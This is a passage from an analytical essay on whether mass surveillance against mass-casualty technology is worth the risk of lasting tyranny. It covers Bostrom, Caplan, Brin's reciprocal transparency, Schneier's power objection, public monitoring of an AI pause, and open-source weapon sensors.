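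The border comparison makes it less likely that the result arose because some counties were already poorer or more rebellious. However, the Stasi recruited people's friends and colleagues and used what it learned to ruin careers. A camera that watches everyone openly would not give people the same reason to suspect their neighbours, so the estimates probably overstate the harm such surveillance would do under good rulers. They also show that the harm can last long after surveillance ends.

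Conformity could make civilisation less safe as well as duller. Researchers may find a cheap vaccine or a better mask that removes the danger from a pathogen, and a government that suppresses unusual research to prevent threats risks preventing such protections too. Rulers who want to keep control may go further and prefer a society in which little changes, because new industries create new centres of power, as when merchants and manufacturers took influence from landowners.

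Frightened people also keep bad news to themselves. Caplan notes that in a totalitarian state, warning of a looming disaster comes close to dissent. He thinks this is partly why such states fail to foresee disasters, and cites Stalin's refusal to believe overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. He grants that these states can be formidable once their leaders take a problem seriously. Stalin, for example, got nuclear weapons remarkably quickly by putting them ahead of everything else in the Soviet economy.

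### Tyranny that could not end

Caplan argues that a captured surveillance system could be a lasting evil, even though most totalitarian governments of the last century fell or softened within a few decades. He starts from George Orwell's novel *1984*, which lists four ways for rulers to lose power: foreign conquest, popular revolt, a discontented middle group, and loss of their own will to govern. Conquest ended Nazi Germany, where he finds no serious internal opposition once Hitler was dictator. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while they were starving millions. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

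In Caplan's account, totalitarian regimes were most vulnerable when a new leader took over. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return in practice to private farming, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms. He thinks new leaders relented mainly because they could see that people in freer countries lived richer and happier lives. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has done, but it then falls behind its rivals and may become easy to conquer.

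A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its leaders would have no freer country to envy and no rival to fear, so they could safely let the economy and science stagnate. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's novel, would also be more stable than the twentieth century was.

The history supports this only loosely. Caplan says the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one data point. He argues that the Soviet leadership could have survived by considering only hardliners for the top job, but he also says Khrushchev's turn against Stalinism was perhaps unforeseeable. If nobody can tell who will turn out to be a reformer, a world state would face the same problem at every succession, though its new leaders would have no example of a better society to follow.

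Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, suggests that a regime could encode its ideology and aims in an AI system that outlasts any leader, though he still considers global domination by a single totalitarian power unlikely. In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He called the figure guesswork and said he had never lost sleep over it.

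Surveillance also makes revolt less likely. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese government purchases of facial-recognition systems with records of local unrest. Officials bought more of the technology after unrest in their area. To test whether it reduced later unrest, the researchers used the weather, since more people protest on fine days and officials can't control the weather. Fine weather increased unrest by less in places that had bought more of the technology. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of towns with more and less unrest. Still, officials who bought the technology may have tightened other controls at the same time, which could explain part of the effect.

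People disagree about whether Bostrom's proposal would lead to a world government. He asks for global governance that can resolve a few very dangerous problems, and leaves open whether states keep control of everything else. The writer Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, made such powers sound modest. He described international inspectors who might search a freezer for anthrax if evidence cast suspicion on its owner, and asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers or their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking.

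Wright's inspectors search a freezer only after they have some evidence, whereas Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon monitors everybody from the start. Against the deadliest pathogens, Bostrom would also let no country opt out. However, Caplan thinks future reformers would need a country that had opted out, as an example of a freer life and a place to escape to. In this scenario, exempting a country could let an attacker through, but it could also keep tyranny from becoming permanent.

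A single worldwide system would also be a single point of failure in a more practical sense. If it seemed to work, governments would probably spend less on vaccines, shelters and emergency planning, and they would be unprepared for the first attack that got through.

### Surveillance with fewer watchers

Secret police have always needed many people. About one in sixty East Germans worked for the Stasi as staff or informers, and China's village camera programme relied partly on residents to watch the footage. Using so many people is expensive, and it also restrains a government slightly, because watchers can leak information, refuse orders or warn their friends.

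AI can do much of this work. Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated in 2007 that people speak about 16,000 words a day. A person would need roughly an hour to read that much, so reading everything Americans say would take more than 40 million full-time readers. In 2025 companies were selling the use of small language models for about ten cents per million tokens, the word fragments that such models process. At that price a model could read everything one person said in a year for less than a dollar, and everything the whole country said for about $260 million. This estimate leaves out the cost of recording and transcribing the speech, and small models make many mistakes, but a shortage of human readers would no longer protect people from this kind of surveillance.

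In 2026 this change led to a public dispute between the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic supplied its models to the military but refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded permission for all lawful uses. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He supported using the models for lawful foreign intelligence.

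The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military uses a lawful tool. The department meant surveillance that the law forbids, but Amodei was also worried about analysis that the law had never restricted because nobody had enough staff to do it.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. It accepted the standard of all lawful uses but said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures,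 finding they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case.

A supplier's refusal is a weak check on surveillance, because a government can switch to another supplier within hours. But the refusal did bring a question about the limits of surveillance into public view and before the courts.

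### Weighing one risk against the other

The choice can be written as an inequality. Let *p*₀ be the probability of a technological catastrophe without the surveillance system and *p*₁ the probability with it, and let *C* be the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the corresponding probabilities of lasting tyranny, and *T* the loss from that. Building the system is then worthwhile if

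(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *C* > (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *T*

Reasonable people can use very different numbers here. Both invented estimates below cover a thousand years and start from Caplan's 5 per cent for lasting tyranny, with tyranny counted as three times as bad as the catastrophe.

| | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe, without and with the system | 40% and 15% | 40% and 30% |
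| Probability of lasting tyranny, without and with the system | 5% and 10% | 5% and 15% |
| Expected benefit, with *C* = 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Expected cost, with *T* = 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Result | Build | Do not build |

The two estimates assign the same level of danger to technology but differ on how well the system works and how safely people could run it. No existing study measures either of these for a system of this kind.

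The losses matter as much as the probabilities. On estimate A, the system would do more harm than good if tyranny were more than five times as bad as the catastrophe. Suppose that the catastrophe kills 1.2 billion people, after which civilisation recovers. With a steady population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years, about 100 billion people would live under a thousand-year tyranny, or roughly 83 for every person killed. Anyone who thinks that a life under totalitarian rule loses more than about 6 per cent of its value should then reject the system even on estimate A. If the catastrophe were extinction, *C* would include everyone who might otherwise have lived, and the case for the system would be much stronger.

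The inequality also leaves out conformity and drift, which would do harm even if neither disaster happened. Adding that harm to the right-hand side makes the test harder to pass.

If Ćirković is right that totalitarianism radicalises some of its victims, *p*₁ could be higher than the system's designers expect. He warns that officials might respond to the new attackers by strengthening surveillance again, creating a vicious circle. He therefore regards opposing totalitarianism, and deradicalising people it has damaged, as protection against catastrophic attacks too. But such people can also come from elsewhere. In the novel he relies on, the heroine's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity through radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo, a real group, developed in democratic Japan.

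Surveillance is most likely to increase successful attacks when it is oppressive enough to make enemies but too weak to catch them. If it stops a share *s* of attackers but multiplies their number by *k*, the number who succeed changes by a factor of *k*(1 − *s*). A system that stopped half of all attackers would therefore increase successful attacks if it more than doubled the number of attackers. One that stopped 99.9 per cent would still reduce successful attacks unless it multiplied the number of attackers by at least a thousand.

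Bostrom has two replies to the fear of tyranny. He argues that some increase in the risk may be worth accepting in return for protection against mass destruction, as in estimate A. He also argues for building a careful system before a crisis produces a worse one. Suppose a crisis-built system leads to lasting tyranny half the time and a careful one 10 per cent of the time. If the chance of such a crisis is 10 per cent, going without the careful system carries a 5 per cent risk of tyranny, and building it doubles that risk. If the chance is 30 per cent, going without carries a 15 per cent risk, so building the careful system reduces the risk of tyranny as well as the risk of mass destruction.

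Cheap AI surveillance strengthens this reply, because governments may acquire the means whether or not anyone designs a careful version. But the calculation assumes that a carefully designed system would keep its safeguards. A frightened government could also remove them, and it would then have working cameras everywhere from the first day of the crisis. Caplan also argues that few of the problems people once thought intolerable turned out to be so, and warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify a world government. If he is right, the people most eager to build the system will tend to overestimate *p*₀.

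## Proposals that everyone should be able to watch everyone

Bostrom and most of his critics assume that officials would do the watching, and disagree about whether they could be trusted with it. Some writers would instead let cameras spread but allow anyone to look through them, including to watch the police. If this worked, people could use the cameras to catch a minister who misused them as well as someone building a bomb.

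### Brin's two cities

David Brin proposed this idea in a 1996 article in *Wired*, which he expanded two years later into a book, *The Transparent Society*. Its first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two cities of the near future. Both have tiny cameras on every lamp post and rooftop, and street crime has nearly vanished from both. In one city the pictures go only to police headquarters, while in the other anyone can view any camera on a wristwatch television. There, a woman out walking checks the next corner, and a parent looks for a child who has wandered off. An officer arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care because she knows that strangers are watching. Citizens can also look into the police station, including the room where officers operate the cameras. This arrangement, in which people can watch whoever watches them, is called reciprocal transparency.

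Brin admits that he would find it hard to get used to either city, but he thinks the cameras are coming anyway. He notes that Britain went from sixty police cameras in the town of King's Lynn to more than 300,000 nationwide in about a decade. He thinks privacy laws would do little for ordinary people, because the police, the rich and the technically skilled would switch to smaller cameras that are harder to find. In his view, people can only choose who may see the pictures. This is too fatalistic about the law. The European Union now bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Brin would probably point to the exceptions, but having to justify each use still limits what the police can do.

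Brin ranks accountability above privacy. He argues that people who can hold the powerful to account can also demand some privacy from them. If they rely on privacy alone, they may never find out that someone has violated it. He gives the example of a restaurant, where diners seldom stare at one another because others would catch them. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole and watch unseen. So Brin's second city keeps homes private and bans cameras from some other indoor places. He leaves many of its rules open, including whether convicted criminals may use the cameras and whether anyone may search a crowd for a particular face.

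Keeping cameras out of homes would also hide anyone making a weapon in a kitchen. Brin's chapter is mostly about police, companies and street crime, but he later discussed mass-casualty weapons at a seminar summarised in the Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*. He called the problem "small kills all" and said some Chinese intellectuals cite it as a reason for centralised control. He replied that centralised societies are stable but govern stupidly, because about 90 per cent of error detection happens between equals rather than from the top down. The summary gives no source for that figure. The general point is consistent with Caplan's observation that totalitarian states are bad at foreseeing disasters. But criticism usually improves a society by exposing mistakes it has already made, which would be too late for a pathogen that killed billions.

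### Mann's cameras

Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto, built wearable computers and cameras. In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) gave watching from below its name. They give the example of George Holliday, who filmed Los Angeles police officers beating the motorist Rodney King in 1991. Holliday provided the evidence but had no say in how it was judged. They note that the film led to a trial but not to convictions. A federal jury later convicted two of the officers.

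In 2001 Mann and his students wore cameras and display screens in the streets, shops and malls of a large Canadian city. Most passers-by accepted filming by other ordinary people. Shop staff and guards generally objected, especially in places with many cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewellers. They were more tolerant if the wearer claimed that his employer required the camera, and more tolerant still if he claimed he could not take it off. These were theatrical performances rather than a controlled experiment, and Mann and colleagues suspect that Canadians defer to authority more than Americans do. Still, the guards' reaction suggests that organisations with surveillance cameras do not expect the public to film them.

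Brin and Mann differ over which way the cameras should point and who should own them. Brin accepts that the state will watch citizens and wants citizens to share its network, which requires the authorities to open their systems. Mann wants people to carry their own cameras and point them at the powerful. One person can start doing this alone, though a guard may throw him out. Mann and colleagues also doubt that watching in every direction would liberate anyone, and warn that it might only serve those who already hold power by getting everyone used to constant recording. Brin has since adopted Mann's word, "sousveillance". Carson reports in *How Do We Stop Big Brother?* that Brin gave a speech urging privacy professionals to look back at the watchers instead of asking them to stop looking.

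Sousveillance alone would do little about private weapon-makers, because a camera trained on the police can show them beating a suspect but not what someone is growing in a basement. To find weapon-makers, people would also have to watch their equals, which Mann and colleagues call coveillance.

### Colleagues who notice

*The Transparent Society: A radical transformation that we should probably undergo*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from Brin's book and applies his idea to weapons. It considers protection against Bostrom's "easy nukes" the most important benefit of openness. In its example, someone discovers how to use very common laboratory equipment to make a virus that could wipe out humanity, and every government fails to recognise the threat. But biotechnology workers can watch their colleagues without waiting for a parliament to pass a special law. They note if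 anyone reads about the method, keeps a copy or seems especially moody, and they see whether anyone goes to the laboratory at three in the morning and starts work on the virus.

This would help with a weakness in Bostrom's plan, whose operators might have only hours to train their software to recognize a new danger. Biologists would already be in the right place and have the right training. Plenty of harmless scientists are moody and work at night, and biologists could clear up many such false alarms with an informal question.

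The protection depends on how many people are paying attention, and someone who works alone at home has no colleagues to notice. If each colleague has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the preparations, the chance that at least one notices is about 88 per cent with 20 colleagues (1 − 0.9²⁰) and 99.9 per cent with 66. These figures assume that colleagues notice independently, but people who expect others to keep watch may not bother to look.

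The LessWrong essay goes much further than Brin and covers that case. Nobody would have any privacy, at home or at work. In the comments, the author adds that it would be illegal to use an obvious secret language, cover a camera or walk out of its sight. This would expose a weapon in someone's kitchen, but it would reduce privacy about as much as Bostrom's tag, and neighbours as well as officials could watch.

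Readers also pointed out that people look at what interests them, which is seldom what matters most, and that a single unnoticed attacker might be enough. The author replied that software would do much of the monitoring. This raises the same problem of error rates as Bostrom's system, although thousands of independent groups could run their own software and would not all miss the same things. The author calls the protection fairly reliable but concedes that it is not reliable enough for such weapons, and sees no better alternative. The proposal would do very little about "surprising strangelets", cases where well-meaning scientists misjudge an experiment.

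The essay sets out three questions that researchers should answer before anyone adopts the plan: whether openness could produce a lasting, destructive orthodoxy, whether an open society about ten times richer than a closed one could survive the closed one's attacks, and what a good legal system looks like when every law can be consistently enforced. If the answers were bad, the author would give up full openness but still want the constrained global surveillance and policing that Bostrom describes, so showing that the plan fails would not help someone who thinks surveillance is the greater danger.

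### Watching an AI pause from abroad

*Petapixel cameras won't exist soon* (2026), another LessWrong post, considers the possibility that governments cause the danger rather than merely overlook it, as in the earlier example. Its author wants the public to be able to enforce a pause in AI development. Governments can already monitor chip factories and large computing clusters, but individuals know only what governments choose to tell them. The author expects the American intelligence community to speed up work on superhuman AI by default, and an official inspectorate cannot easily police the state that employs it.

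The suspicion about one agency is speculative, but governments do sometimes break their own agreements. At Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet government broke a treaty it had signed, and a rival government noticed. If two rival governments were both secretly breaking an AI pause, neither would have much reason to expose the other.

The post lists ways in which citizens might watch an AI project and how a state could stop them. It says that governments do not allow commercial satellite pictures sharper than 10 centimetres and could easily shut down an operator who sold them. They can also declare no-fly zones for drones. The post speculates that they could cut off the supply of gigapixel cameras, which take pictures with billions of pixels. Someone could break these rules once and flee abroad, or leak documents as Edward Snowden did, but neither would allow citizens to keep inspecting the project.

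The citizen could instead put a camera outside the country. The author estimates that a camera would need petapixels (10¹⁵ pixels or more) to distinguish details 0.1 metres across from 10,000 kilometres away. The author doubts that anyone will build one within ten years unless superhuman AI helps.

The number of pixels is not the main obstacle. As a commenter calculated, photographing New York City's 778 square kilometres at that resolution takes about 78 gigapixels from any distance, and someone has already made a 120-gigapixel picture of the city. The harder problem is that light spreads out as it passes through an opening, so a small lens or mirror blurs distant details together however good its sensor is. The width *D* needed to separate details of size *r* at distance *L*, using light of wavelength *λ*, is roughly

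*D* = 1.22 × *λ* × *L* / *r*

For green light, with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, this gives 1.22 × (5.5 × 10⁻⁷) × 10⁷ / 0.1, or about 67 metres. The Extremely Large Telescope in Chile, the biggest of its kind under construction, will have a mirror about 39 metres wide.

Even that would not identify anyone, because a human face would be only about two points wide and two points high. The commenter suggests that facial recognition needs details as small as about 3 millimetres, which would require a mirror more than 2 kilometres wide at the same distance. Another commenter calculates that the mirror would still have to be about 500 metres wide at a distance of 2,500 kilometres. Astronomers can combine several smaller telescopes to get the sharpness of a large one, but if the telescopes were in orbit, the operators would have to control their relative positions to within a wavelength of light.

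The Earth's curvature also blocks the view. A point 10,000 kilometres away over the ground is a quarter of the way round the planet, far beyond any horizon. To have a clear straight line of that length to a point on the ground, a camera must be at least 5,500 kilometres up, which means putting it on a spacecraft. The spacecraft could instead fly at 500 kilometres, where a mirror of about 3.4 metres would be enough, but its owner would need a launch licence, which a government can refuse.

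A roof is enough to hide an AI project's computers from any of these cameras. Pictures from above can show a building site, power lines and cooling equipment, but not what the chips are calculating. To learn that, the public would need records, instruments inside the building or a cooperative employee, and the state can obstruct all of these. If training no longer needed large sites, even the buildings would reveal little.

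This kind of monitoring depends on access that the suspected violator may control. Access can also disappear after people come to rely on it. Cosmic Log's *How watching the watchers could help stop Big Brother* (2025) describes how enthusiasts used public records to track the private jets of Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and other celebrities. The celebrities complained, and in April 2025 the US aviation regulator changed its rules to hide such information. A state can't always block everything, because a rival country might license a satellite or publish its own pictures, but citizens would then depend on a foreign government's permission.

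### Equal information and unequal power

Even full access might not protect citizens. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008) objected in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* that the argument for mutual disclosure ignores differences in power. In his blog version, *Privacy and Power*, he imagines a police officer who demands someone's identification. The officer can then search databases, open a record or put the person on a secret watch list. The citizen gains no comparable power from seeing the officer's identification.

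Schneier suggests thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. Suppose an officer has an exponent of 2, a citizen has an exponent of 1, and each starts with three units of information. The information is worth 3² = 9 to the officer and 3 to the citizen. If each learns three more units, it is worth 36 to the officer and 6 to the citizen, so the gap between them grows from 6 to 30. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure power this way.

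Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that power makes secrets more valuable too, so officials who can hide what they know gain even more from their power. He also argued that citizens can gain power by acting together, for example by joining campaigning organisations, and by setting powerful groups against one another, such as regulators against tycoons or unions against managers. A reader of Schneier's blog added that the example leaves out most of Brin's proposal. In a transparent society, the citizen could see all of the officer's searches and correct the record, and there would be no secret watch list.

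This answers the example but not the objection, because the officer can still arrest the citizen, who has no such power over the officer. Publicity helps only if someone else, such as a judge or an editor, is free to act on it. Brin is wrong that judges throw out the arrest every time police detain somebody for recording them. In 2001 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of a motorist who had secretly taped officers during a traffic stop. A federal appeals court recognised a right to film police openly in 2011, in a case that also began in Massachusetts. Brin's remedy can therefore strengthen courts, newspapers and voters that already restrain the police. A police state has few such checks, so the public there might watch an unjust arrest and be unable to do anything about it.

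The two men agree on more than their quarrel suggests. Schneier wants cameras trained on police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists. He cites the case of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old who secretly recorded a New York detective questioning him in 2005. The detective denied under oath that the questioning had happened. After the recording emerged, prosecutors charged the detective with perjury and offered Crespo a shorter sentence for the shooting he had committed.

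Schneier and Brin disagree about whether ordinary people should be transparent as well as government. Schneier says that forcing openness on government is generally good and forcing it on laypeople is generally bad. Brin asks who would decide which people count as powerful, and he expects the powerful to write the definition and exploit its exceptions. His worry is reasonable for a billionaire or a large charity, but much less so for a police officer on duty, whose authority is set by law. Schneier's one-way rule is safer and easier to apply if the aim is to restrain officials, but it gives nobody a new way to find a private citizen who is making a weapon.

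### Transparency that stops halfway

A reader of the LessWrong essay predicted that any attempt at the plan would go "exactly halfway". Everyone would be able to see his own life, while the most powerful people would keep their privacy on grounds of national security, or because it was supposedly impossible to install cameras on their private islands. He expected them to use this advantage against anyone who organised to remove it.

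The author replied that a half-finished version would not be what the essay proposes, and that people should undo all of it if the attempt failed partway. This reply fails because the people who benefited from the unequal version would have the power to block its repeal. The author also accepts that war games might show that secret services are indispensable, and says this could mean dropping the idea entirely.

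Another reader gave a better answer, that one-way surveillance is already spreading by default and Brin's book is a response to it. On this view, supporters should open officials to public monitoring before anyone else. If that reform stalls halfway, citizens will have gained some oversight of officials without losing any privacy. But it would do nothing about private weapon-makers until much later, if ever.

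In a crisis, the government is likely to gain new surveillance powers before citizens gain the means to watch it. Frightened voters ask the government to watch suspects, but rarely ask to watch the government at the same time. *David Brin's transparency page* quotes a passage from his 1998 book in which he imagined that terrorists had toppled both towers of the World Trade Center. In that scenario, the FBI would then show that coded messages had hindered its work, and ask for new powers. After the attacks of 2001, Congress gave the FBI wider powers within weeks.

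Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, is also sceptical. According to Crypto News Australia's *Web3 Devs Must Prioritise Privacy As Govt Can't Be Trusted*, he wrote in April 2025 that hopes for a fair transparent society rested on "overly-optimistic assumptions", and that people can no longer presume good intentions from governments and companies. This does not refute a finished system of reciprocal transparency, which is supposed to work without good intentions, but the people who build it would need good intentions to include themselves among those being watched.

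### Rule by a hostile majority

According to the Foresight Institute's summary, Brin concedes that a society could oppress itself even if transparency worked perfectly and no official could hide anything. A majority of 51 per cent could openly vote to suppress the other 49 per cent, which he does not consider an improvement on rule by oligarchs.

Exposure also harms some people more than others. Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that a gay person or an atheist in a hostile town has far more to lose than a conventional neighbour. Even if the two share the same kinds of facts about themselves, only the neighbour learns something that could be used against the other.

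Brin's answer is a culture that regards nosiness as the worst of manners, so that people side with whoever says "mind your own business" and treat those who demand conformity as bullies. Many cities already have something like this norm, which is part of why people move to them. But it takes generations to develop, and no law can guarantee that it lasts. It is also least dependable in a panic, when minorities most need it.

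The norm would also interfere with finding weapons, because the biotechnologists who keep notes on a colleague's reading and moods are being extremely nosy. A society could try to punish gossip about private life while welcoming reports of danger, but people would have to agree on which was which, and majorities have often described minorities they disliked as dangerous.

The LessWrong essay argues that if everyone could see how strange other people were, heretics would turn up everywhere, and only complete totalitarianism could silence them all. Seeing this dissent might weaken an orthodoxy that survives because people wrongly believe that all their neighbours support it. But people who expect punishment tend to hide their opinions, and cameras would not reveal what they think. Another reader observed that online mobs already attack people openly, under their own names, and win because they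 are better organised than their targets. Neither author has a convincing answer for an organised majority that feels no shame.

### Secret ballots and other useful secrets

Elections depend on privacy. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports Buterin's argument that bribery and intimidation would be easier if people had to vote openly. When the ballot is secret, someone who buys a vote can't verify how it was cast. After the British general election of 1868, some Welsh landlords evicted tenants who had publicly voted against their wishes. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872.

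A reader of the LessWrong essay relayed a more general form of the argument from an interview with Buterin. The argument is that an institution can design good incentives only if it knows what a person stands to lose by taking an action. When every action goes on a permanent public record, people also have to consider what an employer, a creditor or a future government might do with it. Jurors, for example, would have to think about the defendant's friends, and patients about their insurers. The reader was still quite hopeful about good institutions in an open society but did not explain how they would work.

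Brin can meet most of this objection, because he never proposed opening everything. A society could put cameras in the room where votes are counted but not in the voting booth. In his 2025 talk, reported by Cosmic Log, he suggested that people could rent pseudonyms that carried a credibility rating, so that others could judge an anonymous speaker's record. He also relies on whistleblowers, who are much safer if their employers can't watch them meet a journalist.

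The total version has no such defence. An exception for ballots would be easy to write, but juries, medicine and journalism would need exceptions too, and each one would give someone making a weapon another place to hide.

### An open society at war

A closed enemy could study everything an open country did. The LessWrong essay compares this to a game of chess in which one player sees the whole board and the other sees only some of the opposing pieces. The essay expresses the hope that an open society would become so much richer and more trusting that it could have more pieces, and suggests testing this with war games.

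Being ten times richer than a rival might decide a long conventional war, but it would offer a country little protection against a nuclear first strike. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because an enemy does not know where they all are. If a country published their positions, a rival could plan to destroy them all before the country could retaliate, which would make Bostrom's "safe first strike" more feasible.

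The author also replies that nobody would have much reason to attack a country that could prove it was not plotting anything. This is partly right, since arms-control treaties work in part because inspections reassure each side about what the other is building. But states also start wars for territory or resources, and an aggressor would welcome proof that its victim was unprepared. Arms-control inspectors count missiles and visit bases without publishing where each submarine is on patrol. Such limited openness gives much of the reassurance at far less risk. The objection about war therefore defeats full transparency unless every major power adopts it at about the same time.

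### Laws that nobody meant to enforce every time

Legislators often pass broad laws because they expect the police to enforce them only occasionally. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) predicts systems that notice every act of littering or jaywalking, link it to the offender's government record and alert the authorities and perhaps the public. Giving everyone access to the cameras would not stop such laws from being enforced far more often than legislators expected, and could make the problem worse, since any neighbour with a grudge could search for offences.

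The LessWrong essay lists the problem among its unanswered questions, though its author thinks there is enough political energy to repeal bad laws if legislators anticipate the change. One part of the problem has a simple solution, which is to lower fines as detection improves. If the police catch one jaywalker in a thousand and fine him $100, each offence costs 10 cents on average. When cameras catch every offence, a 10-cent fine deters a calculating pedestrian just as well. If the fine stayed at $100, someone who crossed against the lights twice a week would owe more than $10,000 a year.

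Lower fines do not help when the law itself is wrong. Parliaments can take decades to repeal a law that most people ignore, whereas a government can start enforcing it overnight with a software update. If cameras caught ministers and their children breaking the law as often as everyone else, the publicity could speed up repeal. This is probably the best argument for making surveillance reciprocal, but it works only for laws that the powerful also break, and few ministers break laws against sleeping rough or working without a permit.

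### Openness spreads the method

Anyone who can watch a scientist work can also learn dangerous methods from her. In the LessWrong example, biotechnologists look out for colleagues who are reading about the deadly virus, so they must know what the method for making it looks like, and many will have to learn at least part of that method. Opening the laboratory's screens and notebooks to the whole world would also reveal the method to everyone, potentially including the 8,000 or so people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

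Full openness would therefore improve the chance of catching each attacker but also increase the number of people able to attack. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of the 8,000 could have worked out the method for themselves, and that open laboratories teach it to another 990. Public monitoring would then have to stop 99 per cent of the 1,000 just to limit successful attackers to ten, as many as would succeed if the method had stayed obscure and nobody had monitored anyone.

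The danger is smaller where an attacker also needs something scarce, such as enriched uranium. It is greatest for a weapon made from ordinary goods, the case the LessWrong author most wants to prevent. With public monitoring of AI, the danger similarly depends on what people can see. Pictures of a data centre's power lines reveal little, but anyone who could read a laboratory's code and training methods to verify a pause could also copy them.

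A society could keep the most dangerous knowledge secret and open everything else to public view. Someone would then have to decide what was too dangerous to publish, and to monitor the people who worked on it. The public could not fully check those decisions without seeing the secrets, so citizens would again have to trust officials in the laboratories that most needed watching.

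## Public sensors and public checking of treaties

Full openness would expose everyone in the hope that somebody notices a weapon. Other proposals for public monitoring would have citizens look for the weapon itself. A radiation detector records nothing about the people near it, so citizens could in principle run thousands of them without giving up much privacy to the state or to each other.

### Open sensors for listed materials

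Christine Peterson, who coined the term "open source software", launched the Open Source Sensing Initiative in 2009 through the Foresight Institute, which she co-founded. CIOL, a technology news site, reported that she hoped to steer sensing technology towards both security and civil liberties before it became widespread.

Peterson wanted society to track dangerous materials, not people. Anyone could inspect a sensor's hardware and software and verify that it responded only to weapon materials such as anthrax, sarin and ricin. Not all of the readings would have to be public. She compared this to an election, in which everyone should be able to check the voting machine but nobody should see how a particular person voted.

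She would also leave out illegal drugs. Researchers were already planning to test sewage for them, and a sensor that reacted to a single molecule of a drug could raise an alarm at almost any conference. People would then have good reason to oppose all the sensors, including those that detect sarin.

Peterson argued that fear of weapons leads governments to increase surveillance and sometimes to use force. In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. The US government said a soil sample from the site contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, but it never publicly proved that the plant made weapons, and many experts came to doubt the evidence. Open sensors might have given both sides readings that outsiders could check, but only if Sudan had allowed the sensors near the plant.

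OStatic's *Open Source Sensing Initiative Eyes How Sensors Affect Privacy and More* (2009) reports that she also expected open projects to keep pace with new weapons, because open-source programmers deal with computer viruses faster than others do. The comparison is weak on one point, since programmers can send a correction to every computer within hours, but somebody has to build and install a new sensor.

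Some sensors are easier to restrict to their intended use than others. A Geiger counter cannot record speech, whatever software it runs. But a mass spectrometer, which identifies chemicals by weighing their molecules, can detect cocaine as well as sarin, and a DNA sequencer can read human DNA as well as anthrax DNA. Only software limits what these instruments look for, and the owner can change it. Publishing a sensor's design does not prove that the installed sensors follow it, so somebody would have to keep inspecting them.

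The initiative seems to have faded away. The Foresight Institute's *Smartphone projects foster discussion of ubiquitous surveillance*, apparently from 2011, still called it a current project. There is no sign that the initiative ever produced a sensor or an agreed standard.

Others have since proposed versions of this idea. In *Democratization of Danger* (2026), Bray and Jonas propose sensors modelled on smoke detectors, which would detect the sound of drone rotors or sample the air, analyse the data on the device and send only an alert. They also propose linking the records of different organisations, so that investigators would learn if the same person had bought a suspicious chemical and rented a truck. This would track people, even if the software revealed the records only when they matched. John Horgan went much further in Scientific American's *Grassroots spying might make world peace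 possible*. His public intelligence website would carry sensor data and satellite pictures, but also transcripts of conversations and records of purchases, and he called the loss of privacy "a small price to pay for peace". Monitoring materials alone often gives little warning, so people who want earlier warning tend to start monitoring buyers.

### Permission to own a detector

A government may not want the public to have sensors. In January 2008 New York City's council began considering a bill, drafted at the police commissioner's request, that would have made it a crime to own a biological, chemical or radiation detector without a police permit. The New York Sun's *Council Bill Would Put Limits On Bomb-Detection Technology* reported that the commissioner, Raymond Kelly, feared false alarms and public panic.

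That fear was reasonable, but New Yorkers had recently needed their own detectors. After the September 2001 attacks, the federal Environmental Protection Agency told them that the air near the World Trade Center was safe to breathe. Its inspector general later found that the agency had lacked the data to say so. Julie Shapiro, a local reporter, wrote that many people in lower Manhattan had relied on independent tests, and that concern about such tests led a council committee to postpone its vote on the bill.

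The sponsors revised the bill several times. One version exempted detectors "not possessed or deployed as an early warning device" for an attack. In *Testimony Before the Joint Legislative Budget Hearing on Health*, Beth Haroules asked for the New York Civil Liberties Union how an officer would recognise that purpose. Police could have seized equipment before a judge reviewed the case, and the commissioner who decided on permits would also have heard the appeals. Haroules suggested registering only large fixed installations designed to detect attacks. Peterson saw the bill as a threat to what she called a freedom to sense. It apparently never became law.

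### Volunteers who carry detectors

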